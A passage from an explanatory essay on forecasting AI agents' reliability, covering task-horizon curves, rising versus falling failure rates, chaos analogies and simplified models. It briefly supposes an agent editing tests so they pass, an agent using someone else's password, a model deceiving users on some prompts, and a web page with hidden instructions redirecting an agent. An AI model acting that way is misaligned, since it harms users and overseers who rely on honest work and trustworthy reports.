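|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Longest task with 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |

Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than this one but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Two curves that give similar horizons near 50% success can therefore give very different ones at the higher success rates that most useful work needs.

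The failure rate may only appear to fall. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The agent then completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 36.5% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to fall from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second and 11% in the third because almost all the longer runs that succeed are on easy tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

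*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of the kinds fitted to METR's data can rule out a failure rate that rises within tasks. Curves with k at or below 1, like those Ord accepted, cannot rule out a constant rate either. Running each task twice provides the missing information. In the example, the chance of succeeding twice on a one-hour task is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2, or 41%, the same as the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task, as expected if the rate is constant. If the rate rises within tasks, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a task shorter than two hours.

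When Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs, no agent showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For each of the five most capable agents in METR's earlier data set, the results pointed to a rising rate. But these results depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, such as that tasks of different lengths have the same mix of difficulty. In the later data set, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people. A rising rate could also mean either that mistakes compound or that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for humans. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give agents the same task cut off at several lengths.

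### How far the comparison with chaos holds

A long agent run resembles a chaotic system in some respects. The agent's output becomes part of its next input, and a run can last for thousands of steps. A rare input can change everything the agent does afterward. For example, an agent looking for a recipe might open a web page with hidden instructions to send an email. In the experiments on generated text described earlier, changing one token could also make two runs diverge.

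Within a single pass through the layers, however, errors can grow only until the last layer. Ameisen and colleagues replaced 17 MLPs. If each replacement adds the same error and each layer enlarges existing errors by 10%, the total is about 40 times the error from one replacement, which may be enough to change a token.

The text has no such fixed end, but it also differs from the weather. Farid points out that a text generator's state is the whole text so far, which only gets longer, so it never returns to an earlier state. Lorenz's argument that small differences must grow therefore does not apply, because it assumed a system that keeps coming back close to its past states. The guarantee of steady long-run statistics does not apply either, so an agent's failure rate may differ between its tenth step and its thousandth.

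Agents can also correct their own mistakes, which chaotic equations never do. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps. If it never repairs them, the chance that its work contains a mistake after 100 steps is 63%. If at every later step it has a 50% chance of noticing and repairing an outstanding mistake, that chance settles at about 2%, however long the run. METR compared failed runs by GPT-4 with those of a later language model and found the later one much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it. An agent can only correct a mistake that it can notice and undo, and it can't undo sending an email or deleting a backup.

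### Predicting the outcome but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues that the outcome of a capable agent's actions can be easier to predict than the actions themselves. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play equally well, but she can be almost certain that she will lose. Chess ratings can similarly be used to predict results from a single number for each player. A player rated 400 points above her opponent should score about 91% of the available points, but her rating doesn't show which pieces she will move.

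This works because the grandmaster responds to the beginner's moves. An unexpected move changes the course of the game, but the grandmaster steers it back toward a win. On a smaller scale, the controller who held the logistic map at 0.75 also corrected for disturbances. Anyone who knew her goal could predict the state without predicting the disturbances or her adjustments.

The argument is sound for chess, and it is a good reason not to assume that an AI's effects are unpredictable just because its actions are. But it assumes the forecaster knows the agent's goal and knows the agent is strong enough to reach it. The rules of chess define the goal, whereas training and testing provide only indirect evidence of an AI system's goal, and several goals may fit the same evidence. For example, a programming agent that always makes the tests pass may be trying to write correct code or only to pass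 tests. These two goals lead to the same result until the agent finds a way to edit the tests.

A forecast can also get the outcome right but miss how the agent will reach it, which can matter more. A forecaster who knows only an agent's goal and ability might correctly predict that it will finish a project by Friday, but not whether it will use someone else's password to do so. To predict that, she also needs to know which methods the agent avoids.

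### Properties that a simplified model can predict

A simplified model of an AI system is most likely to predict well the rates and averages over many inputs of a familiar kind, such as how often a language model refuses a certain type of request. It might predict such a rate well even if it often differs from the original model on individual requests. For example, if each model refuses 90% of requests independently of the other, the simplified model gets the refusal rate exactly right, even though the two models agree on only 82% of requests.

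High agreement does not guarantee an accurate rate, either. Suppose a language model deceives its users on 1% of prompts, and its replacement model never does but otherwise behaves the same. The two agree on 99% of prompts, but the replacement model predicts no deception. Developers who want to predict deception therefore have to compare the two models on prompts that produce it.

A simplified model can also predict the broad features of an output, as with the generated images that kept their composition but not their fine detail. It can predict the next token in a narrow domain where developers have checked its predictions, and the success rate on tasks similar in length and kind to those already tested. If an agent has a known goal, enough ability and regular chances to correct itself, a forecaster can often predict that it will reach the goal.

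None of the methods here reliably predicts the exact wording of a long text, the effect of a trigger unlike anything in the tests, or performance at 99% reliability when the data come mostly from tasks with success rates near 50%. Developers can often test for a high success rate directly, but this takes many trials, as with the rare fault in the doubling map. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.01% with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent tasks without a failure.
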